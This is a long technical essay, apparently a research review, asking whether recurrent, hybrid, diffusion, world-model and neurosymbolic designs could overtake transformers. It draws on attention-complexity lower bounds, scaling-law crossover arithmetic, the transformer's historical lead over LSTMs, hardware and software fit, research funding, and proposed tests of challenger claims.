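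The move to the weaker conjecture is simple for the least similar documents. Two documents with no shared keywords have a similarity of zero, and any other pair scores higher. A program that finds the least similar pair therefore shows whether any pair is orthogonal, meaning that it shares no keywords. So does a program that is right only to within some factor, since any multiple of zero is zero.

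The proof for the exact most-similar task across two collections needs one more step, which flips every 0 and 1 in one of the collections and then groups the documents by how many keywords they originally contained. Within each pair of groups, the most similar documents are now those that originally had the fewest keywords in common. The remaining versions, which search a single collection or accept an approximate answer, need longer proofs. Those proofs may well use orthogonal vectors too, but Alman and Yu state the results only under SETH.

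The bounds on computing attention itself have a similar history. Assuming SETH, Alman and Song showed that when head width grows like log n, attention can run in less than quadratic time only if the numbers in the queries and keys stay below about √log n. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, by Gupta, Huang and colleagues, describes this result and extends the barrier to much narrower heads, also assuming SETH. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) derives a quadratic barrier from the orthogonal vectors conjecture for any head width that grows with the text, however slowly.

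The conjecture looks less secure than it did a year ago. SETH was a large part of the case for it, and two related conjectures have also been refuted. In October, researchers found a slightly faster method for 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted the other conjecture in November.

On the other side, Chukhin proved a version of the orthogonal vectors conjecture for constant-depth circuits without any assumption, though such circuits are much weaker than ordinary computers. Logic puzzles also still offer some support. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (MIT Hardness Group, Brunner and colleagues, 2026) points out that a version of SETH for clauses of unlimited length is still open. By the same splitting of variables, that version would imply a quadratic barrier for long lists, though not for the short ones in the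 original conjecture.

Even if the conjecture proved false, practical fast attention wouldn't necessarily follow. Subquadratic algorithms already exist for attention with a fixed head width, but they save little time at realistic sizes. Huang and Chen's algorithm takes roughly n^(2−2/(k+1)) steps for n tokens, where k is half the head width, rounded down. For a head width of 2 or 3, that is close to linear. For a head width of 128, the exponent is about 1.97, which reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 1.5 at a million tokens. The formula also omits factors that depend on head width and could easily cancel that saving.

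### Worst cases and typical text

A quadratic barrier means only that every faster method fails on some inputs, and those inputs may be rare. *Faster Algorithms for Average-Case Orthogonal Vectors and Closest Pair Problems* (2024) presents faster methods for random inputs without contradicting the conjecture. Someone who asks a chatbot to find the two most similar reports in a folder is also unlikely to have chosen the reports to make a faster method fail.

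Some of the limits do extend to random inputs. The counting argument works for most random lists, because random lists can't be compressed. *Ceiling of a Task* shows that, under a slightly stronger form of the TC⁰ assumption, combining rearrangements of five objects is hard on random sequences too. Any sequence can be disguised as a random one by inserting a random rearrangement after each step and undoing it at the start of the next, so a method that worked on nearly all random sequences could also solve the hard ones.

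But ordinary text is not much like a random list or a random series of swaps, and the recall failures that Lindqvist and Orvieto measured barely affected average loss. A proof that a model must eventually fail at recall does not show how much the failures would affect average loss, or how much they would matter to someone checking an account number in a contract. A proof that an architecture can do a task also does not mean that training will find the solution, as Jung and colleagues' 12-layer transformer illustrates.

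## Whether the challengers gain on transformers as training grows

No theorem settles whether a challenger can overtake transformers, so developers have to judge from training runs. They fit a scaling law to small models of each design, then extend both curves to larger training runs to see whether they cross. Small errors in the fits can greatly change the result.

### Shifted curves and steeper curves

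The part of the loss above the floor that even a perfect model would reach is the reducible loss. It usually falls roughly as a power of compute:

reducible loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute in FLOP, a sets the height of the curve and b sets its steepness. With b = 0.050, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%.

Suppose the transformer's curve has the constants a₁ and b₁ and the challenger's has a₂ and b₂. Setting the two losses equal gives the challenger's compute-equivalent gain at the loss a transformer reaches with compute C:

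gain(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₂) × C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the challenger's exponent is larger, its gain keeps growing, and a single number can't describe it. The designs have equal losses when a₁C^(−b₁) = a₂C^(−b₂), so the crossover is at

C = (a₂/a₁)^(1/(b₂ − b₁))

Suppose a challenger's reducible loss is 5% higher than the transformer's at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the transformer's scaling exponent is 0.050. If the challenger's exponent is 0.055, compute has to grow by a factor of 1.05^(1/0.005), or about 17,000, for the challenger to catch up, which puts the crossover near 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the challenger's exponent is 0.053, the factor is about 12 million and the crossover is near 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

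| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Gain if challenger's exponent is 0.050 | Gain if 0.053 | Gain if 0.055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 10²² | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.38 | 0.87 | 1.45 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.38 | 1.13 | 2.20 |

At 10²⁰ FLOP the three cases look almost the same. Across training runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, the difference between exponents of 0.053 and 0.055 changes the reducible loss by less than 1%, but it changes the compute at which the crossover occurs by a factor of nearly 700. The compute in notable training runs has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate used in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, compute takes between four and five years to grow 700-fold.

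### How transformers pulled away from LSTMs

The best-documented case of an advantage that grows with training is the transformer's own lead over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They first tested the small refinements made to transformers since 2017 by removing them one at a time from a 3.6-million-parameter model.

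Each of these refinements gave less than a twofold gain. A better activation function gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44. Moving the normalisation step ahead of attention gave 1.87, and simplifying that step gave only 1.09. The gains also overlapped. When the team reverted four components together, the measured gain was only 1.33, although the individual results implied 3.55.

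The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best results. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By the gain formula, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 1.9.

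The transformer led throughout the tested range, and its lead grew with compute. The fitted curves would cross at around 10¹³ FLOP if extended to smaller budgets, about a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit. If this extrapolation holds, the LSTM would do better below that point, but nobody has tested it.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves in the other direction, to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of 2023. They estimate a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM, made up of three factors:

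- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352.
- A better split of compute between model size and data contributes 3.7. OpenAI researchers had recommended in 2020 that most extra compute go into larger models, and DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study showed in 2022 that data should grow just as fast.
- Improvements with a constant gain contribute 2.6.

The first two factors depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout would have seen about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

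The 2023 figure requires extrapolating almost five orders of magnitude in compute beyond the data. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the biggest transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the true gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860, respectively. That range also assumes the curves are right at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

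The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. The training passages were only 128 tokens long, and the LSTM's error signal passed back through at most 32 of them. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but published little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponent. The finding that transformers have the steeper curve seems fairly safe, since other researchers found the same in speech modelling and in earlier work on text, but the factor of 352 is much less certain.

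### Progress depends on the baseline

Gundlach and colleagues also show that compute-equivalent gain can grow over time even when nobody has invented anything. In their example, a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. The model's gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its gain over a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at 2.

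A challenger can seem to be gaining on transformers if its developers compare it with an old transformer. The xLSTM study, for example, used a dense transformer design from 2023 as its baseline.

The constant factor of 2 for mixtures of experts is in doubt, because Gundlach and colleagues took it from earlier papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two scaling studies in which the gain over dense transformers grows with compute. The gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, so they agree on the direction but not the size. If the gain does grow with compute, transformers' scaling curves have become steeper since 2017, and a challenger whose scaling exponent is good enough to overtake a dense transformer might never catch a current one.

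Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

### Recursion, growth and steeper transformers

Many researchers believe that changes to a network's design shift its curve without making it steeper. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested this on transformers with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. They divided each network into an opening section, a core and a closing section, and varied three things.

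One was a "boundary operator" that acts before the core and again before the closing section. In a standard transformer, each block adds its output to a running total. The total grows with depth, so later blocks change it less and less. The boundary operator rescales the total and adds back the output of the opening section:

new state = Norm(h) + αe

Here h is the running total, e is the opening section's output and α is a learned or tuned weight. The team also varied whether repeated passes through the core shared one set of weights, as in a looped transformer, or had separate weights. They also grew some models during training, starting with two passes through the core and switching to four partway through, so most of the training used a shallower network that needed less compute.

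| Change to a standard transformer | Gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More layers for the same width | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and two core passes with separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, growing to four passes during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Adding layers shifted the curve. The boundary operator and growth made it steeper, but recursion itself did not. The loss from sharing weights between passes was equivalent to a roughly constant 6–8% of compute in the two-pass models and 14–16% in the growing ones. The SMELT project found that savings from looping rose with the budget, but it used mixture-of-experts models and its estimates were rough.

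Chen and colleagues think depth explains the result. If later blocks do little, and larger budgets call for deeper networks, then a standard transformer wastes a growing share of its blocks as it scales. A change that removes the waste would help more at larger sizes. When the team made the models wider without making them deeper, the boundary operator gave only a constant gain, which supports this explanation.

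The study also checked its fitted curve on a larger run, which few scaling studies do. A growing model that reached 7.4 billion parameters, trained with about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, did slightly better than the curve predicted. The gain over a standard transformer at that budget was about 1.8, and the fitted curves imply 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. However, only the growing model was trained at the larger size, so the standard transformer's performance there is extrapolated.

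These effects are much smaller than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The growing model's gain rises by about 9% with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply almost the same rate for their modern transformer (exponent 0.093) over its 2017-style version (0.089), yet they describe that difference as minimal. Calling such a gain either growing or minimal is defensible, because a 9% rise is hard to see in a small experiment but compounds to a factor of about 1.5 over a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

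Even a small improvement in the transformer's slope can greatly increase the compute a challenger needs to overtake it. In the earlier example, the improvement would raise the transformer's exponent from 0.050 to about 0.052. A challenger with an exponent of 0.055 would then overtake the transformer near 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10²⁴, not counting the improved transformer's existing head start. Challengers might adopt the same techniques, though, since growing a network during training doesn't require attention.

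Poor tuning can hide a steeper scaling curve. When Chen and colleagues trained the boundary-operator model with the standard transformer's settings, its loss rose by 0.008 at one of the smaller sizes, and the improvement in slope disappeared. Laboratories that test new designs with settings chosen for transformers could therefore wrongly reject them.

### The challengers' published curves

Purely recurrent models show little sign of a steeper curve: in the xLSTM study, the transformer's exponent was slightly higher.

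Hybrids do better, though apparently by a constant factor. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a standard transformer with a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid that has three recurrent layers for each attention layer. The researchers trained each design at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of data per size, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. When they fitted all five constants freely, the uncertainty was too large to tell the designs' exponents apart. They then set both exponents to 0.22 for every design. The hybrid's data coefficient B came out at 83.7 and the transformer's at 94.9, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. Other things being equal, a coefficient 12% lower is worth about 1.8 times as much data, because the formula raises the ratio to the power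 1/0.22.

The same paper projects that the hybrid's saving in data will grow from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. The exponents in the free fit behind this projection are too uncertain to support it. At 10²² FLOP, the projected difference in loss is 0.042 in the hybrid's favour, with a 95% interval from 0.14 in its favour to 0.06 against.

Full-size models provide a partial check on the fit. It predicted the final loss of the 7-billion-parameter hybrid to within 0.3%. The hybrid's actual loss was 2.14, versus 2.17 for a comparable transformer. For a 32-billion-parameter transformer, the prediction was 0.03 too high, an error as large as the gap between the two designs at 7 billion parameters.

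The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect a constant gain. They treat language as a huge collection of small tasks, a few common and most rare, that a model learns roughly in order of frequency. The exponent then depends on how quickly the tasks become rarer, which is a property of the text. A more capable design can learn some tasks from fewer examples, which lowers the curve without making it steeper.

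The theory fits the hybrid results, but not the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM or the effect of the boundary operator. It also predicts that a recurrent layer that can track swaps will scale better than one that can't, but in the paper's tests, removing the setting that lets Gated DeltaNet track swaps barely changed its scaling.

The choice of recurrent layer mattered. A hybrid with Mamba-2 layers beat the transformer at most of the smaller sizes but was behind at 1 billion parameters. A developer who tested only models of up to a few hundred million parameters might have expected the hybrid to stay ahead.

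*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) reports an apparently constant gain from NESTOR, a design that sends each token to several of eight parallel columns, each with its own attention and experts. Conventional mixture-of-experts transformers needed 1.13 to 1.29 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and the fitted exponents agreed to three digits. Each curve had three fitted constants and only four model sizes, so that agreement is weaker evidence of a constant gain than it seems. Still, the gain persisted up to a billion active parameters.

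Diffusion is the only one of the four groups of challengers with fitted curves that are consistently steeper than the baseline's. Wang and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.0618 for autoregressive models and 0.0624 to 0.0659 for nine versions of diffusion. (The crossovers in the repeated-data studies are a different matter, because there the autoregressive models had begun to overfit.)

The fitted curves can't be used to date a crossover, because they cross only at a loss that no model could reach. By the crossover formula, single-network diffusion with blocks of four tokens would catch up first, at about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. But the fits have no floor, and at that much compute they give a loss of about 0.55 per token. In the studies that Gundlach and colleagues list, estimates of the floor for web text range from 1.68 to 2.01. The text and tokens differ somewhat between studies, but not by enough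 to make 0.55 plausible.

Diffusion may also not be gaining even within the tested range. The version that needed the least training compute, an encoder-decoder with blocks of four, needed 2.8 times as much as the autoregressive model at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and 3.0 times as much at 10²⁰. A pure power law also underestimated every model's loss by about 1.1% in the larger check run, which matters a great deal when the exponents differ by 0.001.

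*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) suggests that uniform diffusion, which replaces words with random ones instead of masks, could eventually outscale autoregressive training. In models of 25 to 570 million parameters, uniform diffusion scaled slightly better than masked diffusion, which an earlier study had found to scale at about the same rate as autoregressive models. This inference combines two separate experiments, and small differences between their setups could account for the whole effect. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the methods directly and, according to Wang and colleagues, found that uniform diffusion needs 23 times the compute of an autoregressive model, so it would have a large gap to close.

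To compare the fitted exponents, we can convert each one into the factor by which the method's gain changes when the baseline's compute increases tenfold. A factor of 1 means the gain stays constant.

| Method | Baseline | Change in gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | LSTM | × 1.9 |
| Transformer with boundary operator and growth | Standard transformer | × 1.09 |
| Single-network diffusion, blocks of 4 | Autoregressive transformer | × 1.14 |
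| Encoder-decoder diffusion, blocks of 4 | Autoregressive transformer | × 1.03 |
| NESTOR | Mixture-of-experts transformer | × 1.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Standard transformer | No clear difference from 1 |
| xLSTM | Standard transformer | × 0.86 |

No current challenger comes close to the rate at which transformers pulled away from LSTMs. All the figures except the first are small enough that tuning, the assumed floor or noise could change them substantially.

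World models and neurosymbolic systems are missing from the table because they have no loss in common with language models.

### Lower loss and better reasoning

Even if a challenger reliably overtakes transformers in loss, it might not overtake them in ability. The answer to a hard problem may depend on a few tokens that hardly affect the average loss. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains ten decisive tokens. A model that gets each one right 90% of the time completes 35% of such solutions, while a model that gets each right 95% of the time completes 60%. If the models do equally well on the other 990 tokens, their average losses differ by only about 0.0005, far too little for any of these scaling studies to detect. A model could also lower its average loss by 0.03 by predicting routine phrases better, without reasoning any better.

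One remedy is to fit a separate curve for the ability in question. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* does this for long texts, fitting one curve to ordinary loss on short web passages and another to a score on government reports that counts only tokens whose prediction depends on distant context. A hybrid can do well on one curve and poorly on the other, so this method would catch recall failures that barely affect average loss. It still measures prediction, not whether a model can combine what it recalls.

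Loss has predicted performance on simpler tests well. Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy across eight benchmarks, and at their three largest budgets the designs ranked in the same order by accuracy as by loss. But they excluded three other benchmarks, including a test of cause and effect, because models that small scored no better than chance or too erratically to compare. Benchmarks for difficult mathematics or long programming tasks could not have distinguished the designs at that scale either.

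The relationship is less consistent in individual subjects. After the main phase of training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo hybrid was 4.3 points ahead of its transformer counterpart in mathematics but 2.5 points behind in programming. A further stage of training on selected data put it ahead in both. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which looped models did about as well at reasoning as ordinary models of the same depth, but much worse at memorising facts. A looped model and an ordinary one could therefore have the same loss but suit quite different tasks. MiniMax's first hybrid passed the standard tests, but its weakness in multi-hop reasoning appeared later, at a larger scale.

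Current models get much of their reasoning ability from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In 64 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 6% chance of finding at least one correct answer to learn from, while a model that succeeds once in 100 has a 47% chance. A design with a modest advantage at the start could therefore learn from many more problems. Forethought considers it likely that such training becomes more effective with scale, but notes that no published work gives its compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. Measuring that relationship would be difficult, because the result also depends on the data and on every earlier stage of training.

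## Whether the challengers trail for lack of research effort

A scaling curve reflects both a design and the work people have put into it. Transformers have had nine years of tuning from the world's best-funded laboratories, so a challenger could be the better design and still lose every comparison. Sara Hooker (2020), an AI researcher, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The opposing view is that laboratories have already tried the challengers and had good reasons to prefer transformers.

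### Chips that suit transformers

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By 1989, researchers had trained deep image networks with backpropagation, the standard way of tracing a network's errors back to its weights, but most of the field took decades more to accept them. The processors of the time did most calculations one after another, whereas a neural network needs a huge number of multiplications that can run at once. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good at this. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores for a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

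For much of that time, symbolic AI had the better tools. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, languages that suit logical rules but are awkward for neural networks, and Hooker thinks this helped keep symbolic methods popular. Symbolic AI eventually fell behind despite these tools. Similarly, the LSTM had mature software and experienced users when the transformer arrived in 2017, but the transformer still overtook it.

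Hooker worries that chips are becoming more specialised. By her figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and it pays off only if its intended use lasts more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for networks already in commercial use. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, describes any idea that doesn't fit such chips as high-risk and unlikely to succeed.

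*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which describes a family of brain-inspired networks from the start-up Pathway, shows how a poor fit with graphics chips can hold back research. The researchers could train one version on graphics chips but knew how to train the others only on ordinary processors. They concentrated on the graphics-chip version because it was between 100 and 100,000 times more cost- and time-effective. They think some of the other versions might learn better than transformers, but the time and expense of training them make this hard to test.

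The transformer also fits the chips imperfectly. *LENS* (2026) points out that softmax and layer normalisation, a rescaling step, can't run as matrix multiplications, so chip designers have to add special units or use capacity from elsewhere on the chip. Some of the good fit therefore came after transformers had succeeded. Linear attention drops the softmax, so it would need less of this special hardware.

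The challengers have also adapted to the chips. Recurrent layers now process text in chunks so that they can use matrix hardware. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the transformer the "ultimate winner of the GPU era", but the rival design it proposes trains as an ordinary image network, which runs well on the same chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for new chips early and so creating a market for them. Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs (2026), went further and announced in September that it would join the chipmaker AMD, partly to get "closer to the hardware".

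Chips built for transformers don't seem to explain why text diffusion trails, though *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests they might. Most diffusion language models are themselves transformers, and filling in a block of text uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Their main handicap is the extra compute they need in training, which a different chip wouldn't obviously reduce.

### Software that doesn't

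Software may be a bigger obstacle for recurrent layers. Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, describes his team's attempts to build hybrid models that year. The standard packages for recurrent layers failed to install, with cryptic errors, and finding a combination of versions that didn't crash could take an afternoon. The software for serving users also lacked speculative decoding and prefix caching. Scholak thinks the lack of prefix caching matters most, because a transformer that reuses its stored work on shared text avoids much of the computation that a recurrent layer was supposed to save.

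MiniMax (2025) had similar trouble with linear attention. Many linear-attention designs spend so much time moving data, even during training, that much of the chip's capacity goes unused unless engineers optimise them heavily. In theory, linear attention becomes more efficient than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but MiniMax still had several problems to solve before it could get close to that threshold in practice.

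More engineering can fix this kind of handicap, sometimes quickly. Moonshot released Kimi Linear the day after Scholak's post. Within hours, the maintainers of a shared library had added its optimised kernel, the low-level program that runs the new layer on a chip.

### What laboratories have already tried

Companies have seriously tried the challengers. MiniMax released a large hybrid model and returned to full attention only after weaknesses appeared that its small-scale tests had missed. Google built DiffusionGemma, and its DeepMind laboratory built Dreamer 4 and AlphaProof. LeCun, who still argues that language models won't lead to real intelligence, spent 12 years at Meta, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). World models were only part of his laboratory's work, but he was a powerful advocate for them at a very rich company.

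A laboratory's choice is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the company needs a good product within months and picks whatever works best with its present staff, software and settings. MiniMax itself expected the benefits of linear and sparse attention to emerge gradually as texts got longer. Laboratories also disagree. Moonshot and Alibaba ran their own tests and chose recurrent-style layers for most of their networks.

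Some promising ideas have been tested only at small scale. Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron project tackled one of MiniMax's problems, deciding where a hybrid should keep full attention. The team trained a network in which every layer could switch between several kinds of attention, then searched for the best arrangement. A 36-layer network with three full-attention layers, seven sliding-window layers and 26 linear ones has about 30.5 billion possible arrangements. Scholak reports that the resulting 4-billion-parameter model wrote text 21 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B with a context of 64,000 tokens, and scored higher on standard tests. Qwen3-1.7B has less than half as many parameters, so the higher scores are weak evidence of better quality. MiniMax-M2 is 57 times as large as the Jet-Nemotron model, and when Scholak wrote, nobody had published a test of the method at that size.

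### How much effort each approach has had

Money is the easiest kind of effort to compare. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's account of its stock-market filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were reportedly $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

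The leading world-model companies have raised far less than Anthropic. Odyssey raised $310 million at a $1.45 billion valuation, one of the larger rounds (Dotson, 2026). That and the $1.03 billion LeCun raised for AMI Labs add up to about 1% of Anthropic's total. Emulate, a start-up founded by researchers who had worked on DeepMind's Genie, was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million (Dina, 2026).

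None of these figures measures research directly. Anthropic still has $131 billion on hand, and OpenAI's costs include serving its users. AMI had only about a dozen employees when it raised its money, according to Dataconomy, so nearly all the research that money would fund was still to come.

| Approach | Funding or spending | Example of a large model or training run | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
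| Leading transformer laboratories | Anthropic: $141 billion raised; OpenAI: $34 billion in costs in 2025 | Mostly secret | Mature |
| Purely recurrent models | – | xLSTM: 7 billion parameters, about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP | Unreliable in 2025, but improving |
| Hybrid models | – | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 2.8 trillion parameters | Partly shared with transformers |
| Diffusion language models | – | Mercury 3: more than 40 times the size of Mercury 1 | Partly shared with transformers |
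| World models | AMI: $1.03 billion; Odyssey: $310 million | V-JEPA 2: 1 billion parameters, over a million hours of video | – |
| Neurosymbolic systems | – | – | Mature checkers, such as Lean |

(A dash means that a reliable figure or description is missing.)

Paper counts are even harder to compare. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, covers 103 works chosen for relevance, so that number doesn't measure the size of the field. Paper counts also understate work on transformers, because the largest laboratories publish so little of it.

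The acknowledgements in *Mamba-3* give some idea of how academic groups pay for this research. Lahoti and colleagues thank several fellowship and faculty-award programmes, a Princeton institute and two companies, Together AI and Cartesia AI. Pathway's models are small. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed the company's chief executive about a version of Dragon Hatchling with 150 million parameters, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 19,000 times as many.

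Lack of research effort is a plausible reason that purely recurrent models and JEPA trail transformers, since neither has been publicly tested at anything like the scale of the leading models. It is a much less plausible reason for hybrids, which have been trained at very large scale and also benefit from most research on transformers, from data selection to mixtures of experts.

### Two forms of hidden rising returns

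More effort would help a neglected design overtake transformers only if the design improved substantially as a result. It probably would if it had increasing returns to compute or research that have not yet been observed.

In the compute form, the challenger's loss is still higher than the transformer's but already falls faster as compute increases. Researchers can therefore train the challenger with more compute until its loss drops below the transformer's, without improving the design.

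Returns to research concern the design's efficiency A, which is 1 divided by the compute needed to reach a chosen loss. Suppose efficiency grows with cumulative research effort E according to

A = k × E^r

Here k is a constant and r is the returns parameter from takeoff forecasts, applied to a single design. A challenger has hidden rising returns to research if its A is lower than the transformer's and its r is higher. (The word "rising" is a little loose, since the challenger's returns only have to be higher than the transformer's.)

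In an invented example, transformers have had 1,000 researcher-years of work and have an efficiency of 100 and an r of 1. A challenger has had 100 researcher-years and has an efficiency of 5. The table shows how the challenger would improve with an r of 1 or 1.5.

| Challenger's cumulative effort (researcher-years) | Efficiency if r = 1 | Efficiency if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 | 10 | 14 |
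| 400 | 20 | 40 |
| 800 | 40 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 158 |

After the same amount of work, the challenger would be well ahead of today's transformer if r is 1.5, but only half as efficient if r is 1. In both cases, the first 100 extra researcher-years would at least double the challenger's efficiency, while that much work would raise the transformer's only from 100 to 110. So a young approach can show large gains per researcher even if it has no chance of catching up.

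A laboratory might still be right to ignore the challenger with the higher r. With 900 researcher-years, it could raise the challenger's efficiency from 5 to 158, or the transformer's from 100 to 190. Working on the challenger yields the higher efficiency only above about 1,100 researcher-years, which is more than all the past work on transformers in this example. If no laboratory made that effort and research on both approaches grew at the same rate, the challenger would catch up only after the effort on each had grown 400-fold, which would take about 17 years if effort doubled every two years.

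So both sides of the dispute could be right. Laboratories may have tested a challenger fairly and made a sensible choice, even if the challenger had higher returns to research.

### Tests that could reveal them

The best test of returns to compute is to publish a prediction before a larger training run. The hypothetical challenger described earlier had a reducible loss 5% higher than the transformer's at 10²⁰ FLOP, a gap of 0.050 if the transformer's is set to 1.0. At 10²² FLOP, that gap should shrink to about 0.021 if the challenger's exponent is 0.055, but only to about 0.040 if it is 0.050, the same as the transformer's. Telling these cases apart means detecting a difference of about 0.02, which is hard, because one of the predictions in *Olmo Hybrid* was off by more than that. Publishing the prediction first keeps researchers from choosing the loss floor and the set of small runs that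 make their curve look steepest once they know the result.

Each design also needs an equal tuning budget, or a challenger can look better just because the transformer was poorly tuned. Suppose different settings change the loss at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best of 40 attempts will have a loss about 0.022 lower than a single attempt. A team that tried 40 settings for its own design and one for the transformer would then report a lead of about 0.022 even if the designs were equally good. Many of the leads reported for challengers are about this size.

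Even equal budgets may favour the transformer, because its starting settings come from years of other people's tuning. Researchers might reasonably give a challenger more attempts, as long as they report how many. They should also repeat the comparison on different training data. MiniMax warns that a result from last month's data mix might reverse on today's.

Anyone measuring returns to research would have to count the research effort, including failed experiments. They could then compare the challenger's first 1,000 researcher-years with the transformer's first 1,000, so that easy early gains don't count only in the challenger's favour. They would also have to subtract improvements borrowed from transformers. If a challenger's efficiency quadruples while its research effort doubles, its r appears to be 2. But if a factor of two came from better training data that would have helped a transformer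 just as much, the challenger's r is only 1.

Mercury's progress is hard to interpret because Inception presented no autoregressive model trained with the same data, compute and tuning. Progress in the ARC-AGI-2 contest is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The winning score rose steeply within a year, but contestants can use open language models, which also improved in that time.

Researchers should choose the test tasks in advance as well. Two equally good models will each win about half of a large set of benchmarks, so a team that runs 40 could pick the 20 or so that favour its design. The list should include tasks on which the challenger is likely to do badly, such as exact recall for recurrent models. It should leave out saturated benchmarks, on which nearly every model scores high, such as those MiniMax's first hybrid passed.

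Finally, a group that didn't invent the design should reproduce the result, as Xu and colleagues did for diffusion's advantage on repeated text. Nobody has independently reproduced xLSTM's compute savings. The May 2026 papers supporting JEPA came from LeCun's circle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and even those papers found current models brittle.

### How the challengers do on these tests

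| Approach | Prediction confirmed by a larger run | Equal tuning | Gains per unit of research | Tasks chosen in advance | Outside replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely recurrent models | Missing | Partial: xLSTM's transformer baseline scaled normally | Missing | Missing | Missing for xLSTM's savings |
| Hybrid models | Partial: the fit predicted the Olmo hybrid's loss, but a growing lead is unproven | Unclear | Missing | Missing | Good for usefulness, missing for a growing lead |
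| Diffusion language models | Partial: the gap remained in a larger run | Poor for repeated text: better tuning removed most of the lead | Missing | Missing | Partial: reproduced, then mostly explained away |
| World models | Missing: no shared measure of loss | Missing | Missing | Partial: outside robot benchmarks, with mixed results | Missing for JEPA |
| Neurosymbolic systems | Missing: no shared measure of loss | Missing | Partial: contest scores rose quickly, but nobody counted the effort | Good: hidden ARC puzzles, on which language models lead | Partial: ARC Prize checked some scores |

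The third column of results is nearly empty because nobody keeps the necessary records. The claim that extra research would improve a challenger more than it would improve transformers is therefore mostly untested. The effect of extra compute is easier to judge, and there the evidence leans against the challengers. Hybrids have done best, but their advantage over transformers seems to stay the same as compute increases.

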